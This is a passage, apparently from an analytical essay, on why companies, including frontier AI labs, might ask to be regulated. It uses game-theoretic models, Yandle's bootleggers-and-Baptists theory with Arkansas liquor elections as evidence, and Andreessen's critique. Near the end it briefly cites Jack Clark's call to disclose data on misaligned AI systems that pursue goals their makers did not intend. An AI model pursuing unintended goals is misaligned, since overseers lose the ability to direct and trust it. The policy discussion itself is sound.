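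Amazon, by contrast, had an interest in lighter rules when it sponsored a more recent study by Francesco Decarolis and Cristiana Firullo. The study found that GDPR compliance costs had cut the profits of small and medium-sized firms, according to MLex's *GDPR needs 'risk-based' changes to combat heavy economic burden, study finds* (2025). If Amazon had gained from those costs, it would have had little reason to draw attention to them. However, it had received a GDPR fine that was the largest until May 2023, and the harm to small firms is a more sympathetic argument for lighter rules than Amazon's own.

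Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, however, concludes that the GDPR significantly reduced concentration in social media between 2015 and 2020, and that the effect then faded. That period begins before the EU passed the law, so some of the decline may have other causes. Johnson warns that most of this literature lacks a clean comparison group of unaffected firms, because many companies outside Europe changed their practices too.

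Overall, the evidence supports the view that a costly rule hurts small firms most when it lacks effective protection for them. There is much weaker evidence that such a rule reliably lets the largest companies dominate a market. The evidence is also of little use for judging competition at the frontier of AI, where the cost of training already keeps most newcomers out.

### Wanting a rule because competitors will have to follow it

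A selfish company can also want a rule that costs its competitors no more than it costs the company itself. Suppose two AI labs each choose whether to develop their next model carefully or fast. In this invented game, the numbers are profits, with lab A's first:

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **Lab A is fast** | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B is careful, A earns 10 by being fast and 8 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 5 by being fast and 2 by being careful. A earns more by being fast, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both are fast and earn 5, although each would have earned 8 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

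A promise to be careful does not help, because each lab earns more by breaking it. If one lab slows down alone, its profit falls from 5 to 2. A law that requires both labs to be careful raises each lab's profit by 3, so each would pay up to 3 to get it. A fine of more than 3 makes being careful the better choice whatever the other lab does, but a fine of 1 would change nothing. A lab that wants this kind of law, called a common constraint, should therefore want it enforced strictly against itself as well as its competitor.

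A company that wants a common constraint should also want the law to cover every company capable of joining the race, including foreign ones, because a single fast lab exempt from the law could take customers from all the careful labs that follow it. A start-up that cannot afford to race doesn't threaten the established labs, so this company should accept a size threshold that exempts it, while a company that wants rents should oppose one.

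Whether labs want a law depends on the payoff of 5 in the bottom right corner. It is low because racing hurts the labs themselves, through rushed products, lawsuits or an accident that turns the public against the industry. If the harm fell only on outsiders, two fast labs might earn 9 each, and neither would want a law that cut this to 8. The public most needs protection in that case. A purely selfish lab will therefore support a common constraint only against dangers that threaten its own profits, though a catastrophe of the kind the companies describe presumably would.

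The 8s could also reflect a less innocent motive, which is higher prices. Salop and colleagues show that a whole industry can profit from a rule that raises everyone's costs if prices rise by even more, in which case the rule has the same effect as an agreement to produce less. Two labs might prefer a slower race because it is safer or because it lets them charge more, and the payoffs in the table would be the same either way.

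Amodei's argument that only a legal mandate could make every company comply is almost exactly the common-constraint argument. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model fits the game less well, because a lab that cared only about profit would never be careful on its own. Either the delay cost less than the game assumes, or profit was not the only consideration.

### A model of developers and the companies that build on them

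Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found a similar dilemma between a supplier and its customer. A general-purpose developer makes a model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
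2. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue from the finished product.
3. The developer brings the model to safety level β₀.
4. The specialist raises it to β₁, the safety level of the finished product.

Either company can refuse to take part, and then neither earns anything. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing customers pay for, so revenue equals β₁. The cost of safety rises with the square of the effort. If the developer's share of the revenue is δ, the payoffs are:

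Developer: δβ₁ − β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

With no rule, the companies split the revenue equally and each contributes 0.25 to safety. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25², or 0.1875. Both contribute too little because each pays the whole cost of its own effort but receives only half of the extra revenue.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to reach 0.49, slightly below the product's existing safety level. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything. If the revenue split stayed equal, the developer could spend nothing on safety and still earn 0.245. The specialist would do all the work and keep about 0.005, just enough to stay in business. In the paper's solution, the companies foresee this and agree on a different split. The developer takes about 88% of the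 revenue, does half the work and earns 0.37, while the specialist breaks even. In both cases safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

The drop is small, but Laufer and colleagues prove that a drop can occur in every game of this form in which the two companies share revenue. In each such game, some minimum standard for the specialist alone makes the product less safe than no standard would. The harmful standards are weak, set below the level the market would have reached anyway.

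If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than the 0.1875 it earned without a rule. The companies cannot reach this outcome through a promise alone because the specialist moves last. Once the developer has delivered a model at 0.5, the specialist can add only 0.25 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. That would leave the developer with 0.125, so it does not make the investment. The law works as a commitment device, which makes a promise believable by removing the option of breaking it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies openly call for regulation.

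The model only partly explains why frontier AI companies ask to be regulated. It has a single developer, so there is no race between labs. It also assumes that safety earns money because customers pay for it, and that nobody outside the transaction gets hurt. The developer earns 0.37 when a weak rule binds only the specialist and 0.25 when rules bind both, so a selfish developer would lobby for light duties on the companies that use its models. IBM's preference in 2023 for rules on particular uses of AI is closer to that than OpenAI's proposed licence or Anthropic's proposed tests, both of which would apply to the developers themselves.

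Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reached a different result with a more detailed model of the market. One developer supplies AI to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each customer. The customers can pay for more safety work of their own before they compete for sales. They bear the cost of chatbot failures, such as unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking.

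Competition leads the developer's customers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may spend too little, because its safety work benefits all of them and the fees it negotiates return only part of that benefit. The customers would together be willing to pay for a safer model, but they can't do so because each negotiates separately. In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum standard for the developer or its customers never reduces total spending on safety, and a sufficiently demanding one increases it. Laufer and colleagues had found that weak rules for downstream companies can backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simplified costs and its lack of direct competition between those companies. Weak downstream rules may therefore be less dangerous in practice than Laufer and colleagues' theorem suggests.

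The two models also differ on who has a reason to ask for regulation. In Tsoy's model, a moderate standard for the developer can raise the profit of the industry as a whole. But the developer has already chosen the level of safety that earns it the most, so a standard above that level must reduce its own profit, and a very strict one might drive it out of the market. So the travel agencies would have a commercial reason to ask for the standard, but the developer would not. If this is right, a developer that asks to be tested must have some other reason, such as a race with competing labs, which neither model includes. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, which AI companies cite most often when they ask for rules.

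### Regulation as insurance

A company may also accept a rule to avoid a worse one. Imagine a developer that sees a 20% chance that an accident will lead to a harsh law costing it $500 million a year, for an expected cost of $100 million a year. A modest law passed now would cost it $30 million a year but would reassure the public and cut the chance of the harsh law to 5%. The expected cost would then be $30 million plus $25 million, or $55 million a year, so the developer can expect to save $45 million a year by supporting the modest law. It would benefit even if the law didn't harm its competitors and even if it didn't believe the law would prevent accidents.

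The harsher law may already exist as a collection of state laws. A developer that sells throughout the United States could face different reporting duties in many states, and federal preemption would replace them with one set. A company might reasonably prefer a single federal law that is stricter than most of the state laws, as long as the extra duties cost less than complying with many laws. It would like a weak federal law even more. A company's support for "a federal standard" therefore reveals little about its motives until the standard's requirements are specified.

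A company can profit from a rule that protects it from lawsuits. If a law exempted developers that pass required tests from liability for later harm, paying for the tests would also protect them against claims that could run to billions. The largest companies would value this most, because a start-up with few assets would go bankrupt long before it paid such a claim and so has less to protect. A liability shield can therefore favour established companies even when every developer pays the same for the tests.

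Customers' trust is the most public-spirited benefit on this list. Buyers cannot easily check whether a model is safe, and they have good reason to discount what its maker tells them. An independent test makes the maker's safety claims believable, and companies that already spend heavily on safety gain the most from this. Montgomery said in 2023 that public trust is IBM's "license to operate". CNIL makes the same case for data protection, drawing on the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that markets need trust but do not produce it spontaneously. It cites research that links the costs of complying with privacy rules to better data security and greater consumer trust. CNIL concedes that the effect is hard to measure, because a market without trust usually disappears, leaving researchers nothing to observe.

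### What each reason predicts

A company's public statements could fit any of these reasons, since all of them lead it to say that it welcomes regulation. The reasons differ more in the terms the company will try to write into a law:

| Term of the law | Raising rivals' costs | Common constraint | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for small developers | Opposes it, unless the competitors it fears are above the threshold | Accepts it for companies too small to race | Accepts it if it helps the law to pass |
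| Cost to the company itself | Lower than the gain from higher prices | High enough to change how fast it works | Low, and close to what it already spends |
| Enforcement | Strict towards newcomers | Strict towards every serious competitor, itself included | Visible enough to reassure the public, with mild penalties |
| Preemption of state laws | Wants it if state laws spare its competitors | Can do without it if the state law binds every lab | Wants it badly |
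| Protection from lawsuits | Welcome, but not the purpose | Unwelcome if it weakens the reason to be careful | Wants it badly |

Some requests fit more than one motive. A strict federal test that exempts small developers and overrides state law could come from a lab that wants its competitors to slow down, or from one that mainly wants to escape fifty sets of rules. Rent-seeking is a poor explanation for it unless the exemption threshold is low. If Congress kept the test but removed the preemption clause, a company that wanted the common constraint would still have most of what it asked for, while one that wanted insurance would have lost its main reason to support the bill.

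## The bootleggers-and-Baptists model

A company that would profit from a rule needs a legislature to pass it, but it can hardly argue in public that the rule would hurt its rivals more than itself. It needs a better reason, and often another group is already giving one. The American economist Bruce Yandle built a theory of regulation on this overlap of interests.

### Where the model came from

In 1976 Yandle temporarily left his university post to join the president's Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed rules proposed by the environmental, transport, trade and health agencies. He recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that he arrived believing regulators chose expensive methods because they had not been taught economics. Petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a single target for the whole plant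 would have removed as much pollution for much less money.

He found that many regulators already knew quite a bit of economics. The industries surprised him even more, because their representatives did not always oppose the costly rules and sometimes feared that he and his colleagues would get rid of them. He went back to his university unable to explain this.

He eventually concluded that regulators were trying to avoid making mistakes, enforcing complicated rules and annoying legislators, rather than to minimise costs to society. Requiring an equal cut at every smokestack suited them because it was easy to check and looked fair. Companies and their workers, he thought, wanted protection from competition, new technology and losses, and a carefully written rule could provide it while the public saw only the rule's stated purpose.

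### The Sunday closing law

Yandle named the theory after a story he had heard as a young man in Georgia. Richard McKenzie, a former colleague, writes in Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020) that people there often said bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor from the woods, supported the Baptist churches' campaigns against legal sales. Yandle's 1983 article tells the story in only a few sentences and does not document any particular law, so the story illustrates the theory but is not evidence for it.

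Suppose a state closes its legal bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Some people still want to drink, and the bootlegger has no legal competitors that day, so he sells more and can charge more. The legal sellers lose a day's trade. The Baptists, who believe drinking on the Sabbath is wrong, get a Sunday without open bars.

Only the Baptists campaign in public, because open support from the bootleggers would embarrass everyone. The bootleggers instead pass some of their expected profit to politicians, so a legislator who votes for the law gets campaign money from them and a respectable reason from the Baptists. The officials who enforce the law are also content, since they can easily see whether a bar is open.

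### What the model claims

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) gives a fuller statement. The theory is about social regulation, which covers matters such as health, safety and the environment, as opposed to economic regulation of prices or entry. It combines several claims, any of which could be false while the others were true:

1. Social regulation lasts when both groups demand it. Moral argument cannot do the job alone, and nor can campaign money.
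2. Baptists make the rule respectable. Once it has passed, they also watch that the authorities enforce it, which the bootleggers could not decently do themselves.
3. Bootleggers supply money, and they care about the details of the rule, while Baptists may care more about the principle.
4. The two groups need not cooperate, or even talk to each other. They only have to support the same rule.

Yandle's followers have softened the first claim. The Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers* (2015) says that either group can succeed alone but is less likely to, and that bootleggers have a better chance than Baptists. This version is more plausible but harder to test, because a single law passed with only one group's support no longer contradicts the claim.

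Yandle and his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, define both terms in their 2014 book *Bootleggers and Baptists*. As quoted in Carolina Journal's *Bootleggers, Baptists Cause Economic Losses*, "Baptist" refers to group action driven by an "avowed" moral purpose or a wish to serve the public interest, and "bootlegger" refers to political action in pursuit of narrow economic gains. Bootleggers need not break the law, and Baptists need not be religious, or even sincere, since the purpose only has to be avowed. Because the terms describe actions, one organisation can be both.

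Yandle offers a simple way to tell the groups apart. Both support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists might well also support a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not, because they want less competition, not less drinking. A proposal to replace the sales ban with a drinking ban would therefore reveal what each group wanted.

This test works on what people lobby for, but it is less reliable on the text of a law. A state that bans sales but allows drinking has not necessarily given in to bootleggers. Inspecting bars is much cheaper than inspecting homes, and Yandle himself says regulators prefer rules that are cheap to enforce, so they might have chosen the same law even if bootleggers had spent nothing to influence it.

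A law's failure to achieve its purpose is ambiguous evidence of bootleggers for a similar reason. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Blue Laws and Other Cases of Bootlegger/Baptist Influence in Beer Regulation* cites research by Lovenheim and Steefel, who found little change in fatal road accidents in states that repealed their Sunday sales bans. The centre takes this as a sign of bootleggers' influence. But a Baptist who wanted a ban to keep the Sabbath holy would not think it had failed because it did little to prevent car crashes.

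### What it adds to Stigler and Peltzman

Yandle calls his theory a footnote to the work of Stigler and Peltzman. Stigler explained why a few companies with a lot at stake can outbid a public whose members each lose only a little. But politicians nearly always justify the favours they grant, which they would have no need to do if the public never noticed. In Peltzman's model, the regulator has to worry about consumers' resentment, but the equation doesn't include anything, such as a moral argument, that could make consumers resent one price rise less than another.

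In the invented market used above to illustrate Peltzman's theory, the regulator lost as much support by raising the price by one as it gained from four units of industry profit, and it chose a price of 4. Now suppose that a respected church or medical association endorses the rule, and consumers mind the price rise only half as much. The regulator then loses only as much support by raising the price by one as it gains from two units of profit. It raises the price to 5, and the industry's profit rises from 12 to 15 even though the industry's own political strength has not changed.

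McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking*, describe the same effect as protection against scandal. Voters who don't know about a favour can later learn of it from a journalist or a rival candidate. Amazon, for example, cancelled its plan for a second headquarters in New York after a local backlash against $3 billion in public subsidies. A moral justification makes such a backlash less likely, so politicians supply more regulation and companies are more willing to ask for it.

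The model helps explain the health, safety and environmental rules that Peltzman found hard to reconcile with capture theory. Yandle argues that particular companies often wanted these rules. Producers of high-sulphur coal, for instance, welcomed a law that made new power plants install costly scrubbers. There is also already a moral case for such rules, so a company can ask for them more safely than it can ask for a guaranteed price.

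### When bootleggers pay the Baptists

If moral support is useful, a bootlegger might gain by paying for more of it. Shogren (1990) modeled this decision formally in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*. The bootlegger wants the rule for profit, the Baptist wants it for the public good, and the bootlegger can pay for some of the Baptist's lobbying. Shogren proves that the bootlegger's most profitable subsidy is greater than zero unless a certain set of conditions holds. In a controversial case, money that arrives through the Baptists makes the rule easier for a politician to support.

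Suppose a liquor store will earn an extra $300,000 if the county next door stays dry. Each $10,000 it spends lobbying in its own name raises the chance of this by two percentage points, which is worth $6,000 on average, so open lobbying loses money. The same $10,000 given to a church campaign raises the chance by five points, worth $15,000. The store should therefore fund the church campaign until another $10,000 would add less than the three and a third points needed to break even.

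Anyone who then looked up the store's own lobbying spending would find none. Shogren concludes that outsiders will find it extremely difficult to separate rent-seeking from public-interest activity, and that published estimates of rent-seeking may be too low. A researcher who expects hidden subsidies may also make the opposite error and mistake a sincere campaign for a paid one.

The subsidy is a bad investment if the church responds by cutting its own spending by the same amount, or if people would stop listening to the church once they found out about the subsidy. Some Baptists will also refuse the money. McLaughlin and colleagues write that if Baptists could simply be bought and sold, "they wouldn't really be Baptists".

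### Four ways the groups can interact

A subsidy is only one possible relationship. Smith and Yandle's book distinguishes four, which Sloboda (2017), in a review of *Bootleggers and Baptists*, illustrates with examples:

- Covert: the bootlegger adopts the Baptist's language. An industry that wants less foreign competition, for example, asks for import restrictions to protect consumers from shoddy goods.
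- Non-cooperative: one of the groups is divided, and part of it sides with the other group. Companies with a new, cleaner technology might join campaigners against the older companies in their own industry.
- Cooperative: the groups work together openly, as large retailers, insurers, unions and health-care activists did for the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010.
- Coordinated: a politician brings the groups together. President Clinton did this with the housing industry and campaigners for home ownership, who then pressed for looser lending standards.

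The categories are somewhat loose. The John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the Growth of Social Regulation* (2015) describes the non-cooperative mode as both groups pursuing the same goal separately, rather than as a split within one of them. This is closer to the original story, in which the two never meet.

Yandle had noticed the covert mode by 1999. When members of Congress from oil-producing states attacked the tax subsidy for ethanol, a fuel made from corn, the National Corn Growers Association celebrated Earth Day 1998 by advertising ethanol's benefits for the climate. The subsidy survived, and Yandle credits the appeal to global warming, though the growers would have wanted the money even without climate change.

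This mode is hard to reconcile with Yandle's 1999 definition, which requires two "distinctly different groups", because a bootlegger who makes the moral case himself is only one group. If moral language is enough, the model no longer predicts that a profitable rule needs independent moral supporters. It makes only the undisputed prediction that companies will give a public-spirited reason for what they want.

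### The Arkansas liquor elections

The best evidence for the model comes from Arkansas, where the metaphor is almost literally true. Each county there can vote to ban or allow alcohol sales. When a dry county considers allowing them, its churches object, and so do the liquor stores just across the county line, which have been selling to its residents. For his article *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, published in the journal *Public Choice*, Jeremy Horpedahl, an economist at the University of Central Arkansas, used the financial reports that campaign committees must file to find out who had paid for the opposition. He also searched local news coverage for signs of help other than money.

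Since 1993, supporters of a change have needed signatures from 38% of the county's registered voters to hold one of these elections. Turnout is rarely above 50%, so a successful petition has more than enough supporters to win. *Arkansas' Alcohol Fight* (Horpedahl, 2020) counts at least 21 attempts to legalise sales in a county since 1993. Only ten got enough signatures, and all ten passed. Opponents who wait for the vote have therefore almost certainly lost, and their best chance is to challenge the signatures in court, which takes money.

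Horpedahl described campaigns in several counties in a 2021 article for the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*. In Marion County in 2006, a church group raised less than $2,000 a month before the vote, spent most of it on signs and newspaper advertisements, and lost. In Sharp County in 2008, a committee funded almost entirely by churches raised over $18,000, and a separate committee raised just over $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and distributors across the border in Missouri. The two committees spent 94.5% of their combined budgets on legal fees. Both sued, the courts merged the cases, and the Arkansas Supreme Court threw out enough signatures to keep the question off the ballot.

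The church group was unhappy about the merger, and one member told a newspaper that taking alcohol money had always been "out of the question". Horpedahl sees no reason to doubt this. The case supports Yandle's claim that the groups don't need to cooperate, since both won even though one publicly disowned the other.

Four years later, the stores in the area did not form a committee. The churches raised about $11,000 and spent over three quarters of it on advertising and nothing on lawyers. Sharp County voted to allow alcohol sales.

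Later contests were more expensive. Liquor stores spent $119,900 in Craighead County and $280,000 in Faulkner County in 2014, and a store-funded group raised more than $300,000 in Johnson County in 2016. All three petitions failed. In Craighead, stores in two neighbouring counties provided all of the registered opposition's funding, but the local television station interviewed the director of a religious organisation and did not mention the stores' donations. Churches also helped with harsher tactics. One pastor published the names of everyone who had signed a petition, supposedly so that people could check for forgeries.

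Horpedahl later counted eleven counties that had legalised sales since 2006, including two that voted in 2020. In ten of them, the stores had no committee or raised little money. The exception was Saline County, where the stores raised $157,500 but supporters of legalisation raised over $700,000, most of it from Walmart.

The stores and churches were also on the same side in 2014, when Arkansas voted statewide on whether to legalise alcohol sales in every county. Reason's *A Modern 'Baptist and Bootleggers' Coalition Fights Arkansas Liquor Initiative* reported that existing sellers were teaming up with local religious leaders. According to Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Alcoholic Beverage Initiative (2014)*, opponents raised over $2.4 million and supporters about $607,000. The measure failed. One Baptist pastor in the opposition said he had also worked with Mississippi casinos to fight gambling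 in Arkansas.

Horpedahl's study improves on most writing about bootleggers and Baptists because it records who paid and how much, and because it includes failed attempts at restriction instead of only looking for interested parties behind existing laws. The pattern he found is strong, but the stores chose which contests to enter. If they spent money mainly where a petition looked weak, they would have won more often than the churches did alone even if their money had made little difference. In Sharp County, the churches in 2012 had less money than the 2008 coalition and also spent none of it on the method that had worked, so the effects of money and method are hard to separate.

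The study provides better evidence that bootleggers matter than that Baptists do. Churches opposed legalisation almost everywhere, so Horpedahl could compare cases where liquor stores joined them with cases where they didn't, but had hardly any cases where stores opposed it alone. In Sharp County the decisive step was a court's ruling on signatures, and a court can reject invalid signatures without a moral reason. The churches may have discouraged people from signing, or made a campaign funded by liquor stores look respectable, but the financial reports don't measure how much this helped.

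Horpedahl's results also do little to support Shogren's prediction, since the stores mostly paid for their own committees instead of subsidising the churches. Exceptions include a pastor in Jacksonville who could not raise money from churches and openly accepted help from liquor stores. Compulsory disclosure may explain why such subsidies were uncommon, since a church could not have kept them secret.

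### A test across industries

McLaughlin and colleagues tried to test the model on federal regulation as a whole. They reasoned that if moral cover makes influence easier, political spending should increase social regulation more than economic regulation. They compared lobbying spending by 29 industries from 1998 to 2012 with the number of federal restrictions likely to affect each industry, and separated social regulators, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, from economic regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission.

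Social regulation did respond more. In the most complete analysis, 10% more accumulated lobbying in one year was associated with about 0.9% more social regulation and 1.3% less economic regulation the next year. The difference for campaign contributions was in the same direction but smaller.

These figures do not show that companies were lobbying for the rules. An industry that expects many new safety rules will spend more to fight them, which would also make lobbying and social regulation rise together. McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that the correlation supports their account of risk in either direction. That makes the result less informative, because only a company that asks for a rule, not one that resists it, is a bootlegger for that rule. McLaughlin and colleagues also have no data on Baptists. They assume that moral cover is easier to find at a social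 agency but do not measure it.

### Does the model fit everything?

Yandle wrote in 1999 that once someone explains the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be "everywhere". He meant this as a point in the theory's favour, but it is also the main reason to be suspicious of it. Almost any law makes some company better off, because it raises a competitor's costs or creates demand for a product, and almost every law has a stated public purpose. Someone who starts with an existing law and looks for both parties will nearly always find them. McKenzie remembers that colleagues who heard the idea kept asking what was wrong with it, because it seemed "too neat and settled".

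One of Yandle's examples shows the problem. In the early 1990s, court decisions and federal rules to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Lumber prices rose, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on only 320,000 acres, earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, up 81% from a year earlier. The company had also employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own, which suggests an interest in the outcome. But the profit by itself shows only that Weyerhaeuser benefited from the restrictions. To show that the restrictions needed a bootlegger, Yandle would need evidence that they would have failed or been repealed without one.

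Exceptions to the model also tend to get explained away. Smith and Yandle describe the American bank bailout of 2008 as the work of "a bootlegger without a Baptist", conceding that a policy does not always need both. Art Carden, who reviewed their book for the Independent Institute, disagreed. When he had criticised the bailout to a group of senior citizens, several objected that they lacked the time or money to survive a recession, and he took this as a sign that the bailout probably did have Baptists. But if a few worried people in an audience are enough, every law has Baptists and the model can have no exceptions of this kind.

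Dwight Lee, an economist who admires the theory, thinks it is wrong about some laws. Smith and Yandle compare moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries to a sailboat without a breeze. In *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, Lee offers a counterexample in laws against price gouging, which forbid sellers to charge very high prices after a natural disaster. Local shops don't clearly gain from these laws, which keep outside sellers away but also hold down the shops' own prices. Politicians pass the laws because voters are angry at profiteers, so no organised moral group has to campaign for them. Lee points out that Yandle's 1983 article leaves voters out.

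His example is a problem for the claim that lasting social regulation needs both groups. A defender could reply that angry voters are the Baptists and that some shop somewhere must benefit, but if that were enough, no regulation could be a counterexample.

### Why some coalitions form and others do not

The model is also weak at predicting which coalitions will appear. Geography explains some of the Arkansas cases, since a dry county surrounded by other dry counties has no liquor store close enough to have a stake in the outcome. It does not explain Sharp County, where stores spent heavily in 2008 but did not get involved in 2012. Horpedahl supposes that the stores no longer thought it was in their interest to fight, but leaves the reason to future research, so the change remains unexplained.

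*Bootleggers, Baptists, and Political Entrepreneurs*, an article in *The Independent Review*, proposes that political entrepreneurs are the "glue" that holds these coalitions together. This is plausible where someone has to introduce the groups to each other, as in Smith and Yandle's coordinated mode. But it replaces one question with another, because the theory would then have to predict where entrepreneurs will appear.

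A coalition of both groups can still fail. Carden retells a story from Smith and Yandle's book in which the Salvation Army, in late nineteenth-century London, was persuading people to stop drinking and drawing worshippers away from Methodist congregations. Brewers and bar owners worked against it through local government, and Methodists wanted the authorities to require permits for religious parades. The coalition had money and a respectable cause, but it lost after the London *Times* defended the army's freedom of speech.

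Real disputes usually have moral arguments on both sides. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, draws on her experience as a federal regulator under several presidents and finds that the moral arguments that win vary a lot from one administration to the next. If so, we can't judge much about a company's chances from its having a moral ally unless we also know who is in power.

### A theory and a slogan

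Most of the institutions that promote the model favour free markets. The Cato Institute published Smith and Yandle's 2014 book, and the Mercatus Center, which published the essays in Yandle's honour, describes itself as a source of market-oriented ideas. This may explain why the model's users apply it mostly to rules they dislike, but it is no reason to think the model false.

Under the model, a rule that bootleggers support can still be a good one. Judging it requires knowing how it affects everyone else, not only how much the bootleggers profit. Cato's 2015 article argues against regulation but concedes that bootleggers have increased government support for national defence and environmental protection, which people want to some degree, while making both more expensive and less effective than they could be.

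The same article says that bootleggers for freedom are "as rare as unicorns", because a company usually gains more from a special favour than from general liberty. But Walmart was a large one in Arkansas. It expected to sell alcohol in the counties it helped to make wet, and it paid most of the cost of legalisation in Saline County. The model applies to Walmart as well as to the liquor stores, and a company that pays to repeal a rule can also find allies who want it repealed on principle. Conversely, Dudley reports that companies that favour less regulation in general often join coalitions to keep a particular rule.

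### What would count against it

The charge that nobody can falsify the model is fair when people apply it to laws that have already passed. It is less fair if a researcher names the likely bootleggers from a draft, before anyone knows who has profited, and then watches what they do. Several observations would then count against Yandle:

- A costly social rule lasts for years although no company stood to gain from it. Laws against price gouging may already be an example.
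- A rule survives after its bootleggers lose interest. Yandle argued in 1983 that new technology, population shifts, changes in costs or new information can turn an industry against a rule that used to protect it. He cites the telephone company AT&T, whose monopoly became less valuable to it once the rules barred it from more promising new markets. If rules usually outlived such changes, bootleggers would not be what keeps them in place.
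- Companies get the rules they want just as often without moral allies as with them. Arkansas could not provide this comparison, because the churches were nearly always there.
- The supposed bootleggers do not care about the details. Yandle predicts that they will fight for the clause that limits competition and lose interest if a legislator offers to achieve the same public purpose without it.

The last of these is the easiest to observe in a single dispute, because legislators often amend bills and companies have to respond. If an amendment replaced the Sunday law's ban on liquor sales with a ban on drinking, a liquor seller who still supported the law would be giving up his profit, and Yandle's model could not explain why.

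## Who plays which part in the dispute over frontier AI

On 6 June 2023, three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Marc Andreessen published an essay that applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists model to AI. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in technology start-ups. Opponents of AI regulation still use the argument from his essay.

### Andreessen's bootleggers

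In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) sorts the people who call for AI rules into two groups. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. A month later, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (Confino, 2023), he again said that large companies wanted a cartel under government protection.

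In Yandle's Sunday closing story both groups get what they want, but Andreessen expects the bootleggers to win and the Baptists to lose, "even when the Baptists are right". His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to prevent another financial crisis, and the largest banks then grew much larger. In *The Precautionary Empire*, an essay for Andreessen's firm, McCune (2025) adds that more than a thousand small community banks have closed since the act passed. But small American banks had been disappearing since the 1980s, and counting banks does not show whether the law made another crisis less likely.

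Andreessen also suspects some of the Baptists. Anyone who receives a salary or grants to "foster AI panic", he writes, is probably a bootlegger. This stretches the term, because Yandle's bootlegger profits from the restriction itself, as the liquor seller does when the bars close. A researcher at an advocacy group has an interest in continued alarm, because she might lose her job if a law solved the problem. Her claims should be checked for that reason, but the interest doesn't lead her to prefer a rule that shuts out small developers. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objects that one link in this passage leads to Stanford researchers who had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

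Andreessen concedes that attacking people's motives is not enough, and he promises to consider their arguments on the merits. His main answer to the fear of extinction is that AI is not alive and so cannot have goals or want to kill anyone. Whether the danger is real does not depend on who profits from it or how greedy chief executives are, so sorting people into Baptists and bootleggers adds little to his case against the risk itself.

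### Versions that allow for sincerity

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a milder case that is harder to answer. It calls many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and allows that some people in the industry may share their fears. It argues that sincerity doesn't change the outcome, because advocates still convince legislators that AI is dangerous, legislators still need the companies' expertise to write the rules, and the companies use that dependence to shift costs onto others.

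R Street also explains why AI companies would want protection. Five or six companies have traded the lead at the frontier, about ten more are close behind, and the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023. The exemption for start-ups that Altman proposed would probably not cover those ten, so it does not fully answer the charge. But companies of that size can afford an audit, so a rule that only added a fixed cost would not hold them back.

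Yandle suggests in Reason that a company that helps to set the standards for everyone has a first-mover advantage, since it can steer them towards what it already does. He also worries about the "sandboxes" in the European approach, in which developers and officials try out new products together. Companies could learn what their competitors are developing, and might then compete less. He compares this unfavourably with traditional regulation, which sets limits and lets companies compete within them, though he says it has problems too. His complaint is partly about the form of regulation, not only about who asked for it.

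R Street prefers private governance, such as voluntary standards bodies and insurers that compete to offer credible assurances of safety. This could work well when a faulty product harms the customer who bought it, because that customer can switch to a supplier with stricter checks. The victims of an engineered epidemic would have no such choice. R Street argues that safety laws invite capture however large or small the risk is. Even if that is true, the size of the risk matters, because a captured rule may be worth having if it prevents a catastrophe.

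### The exchange between Sacks and Clark

In October 2025 the White House made the accusation. On 13 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. In it he called advanced AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was "deeply afraid". He asked people in AI to spend more time listening to labour groups, religious leaders and the general public. He also wanted the public to force companies to release data on jobs, users' mental health and misaligned systems, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

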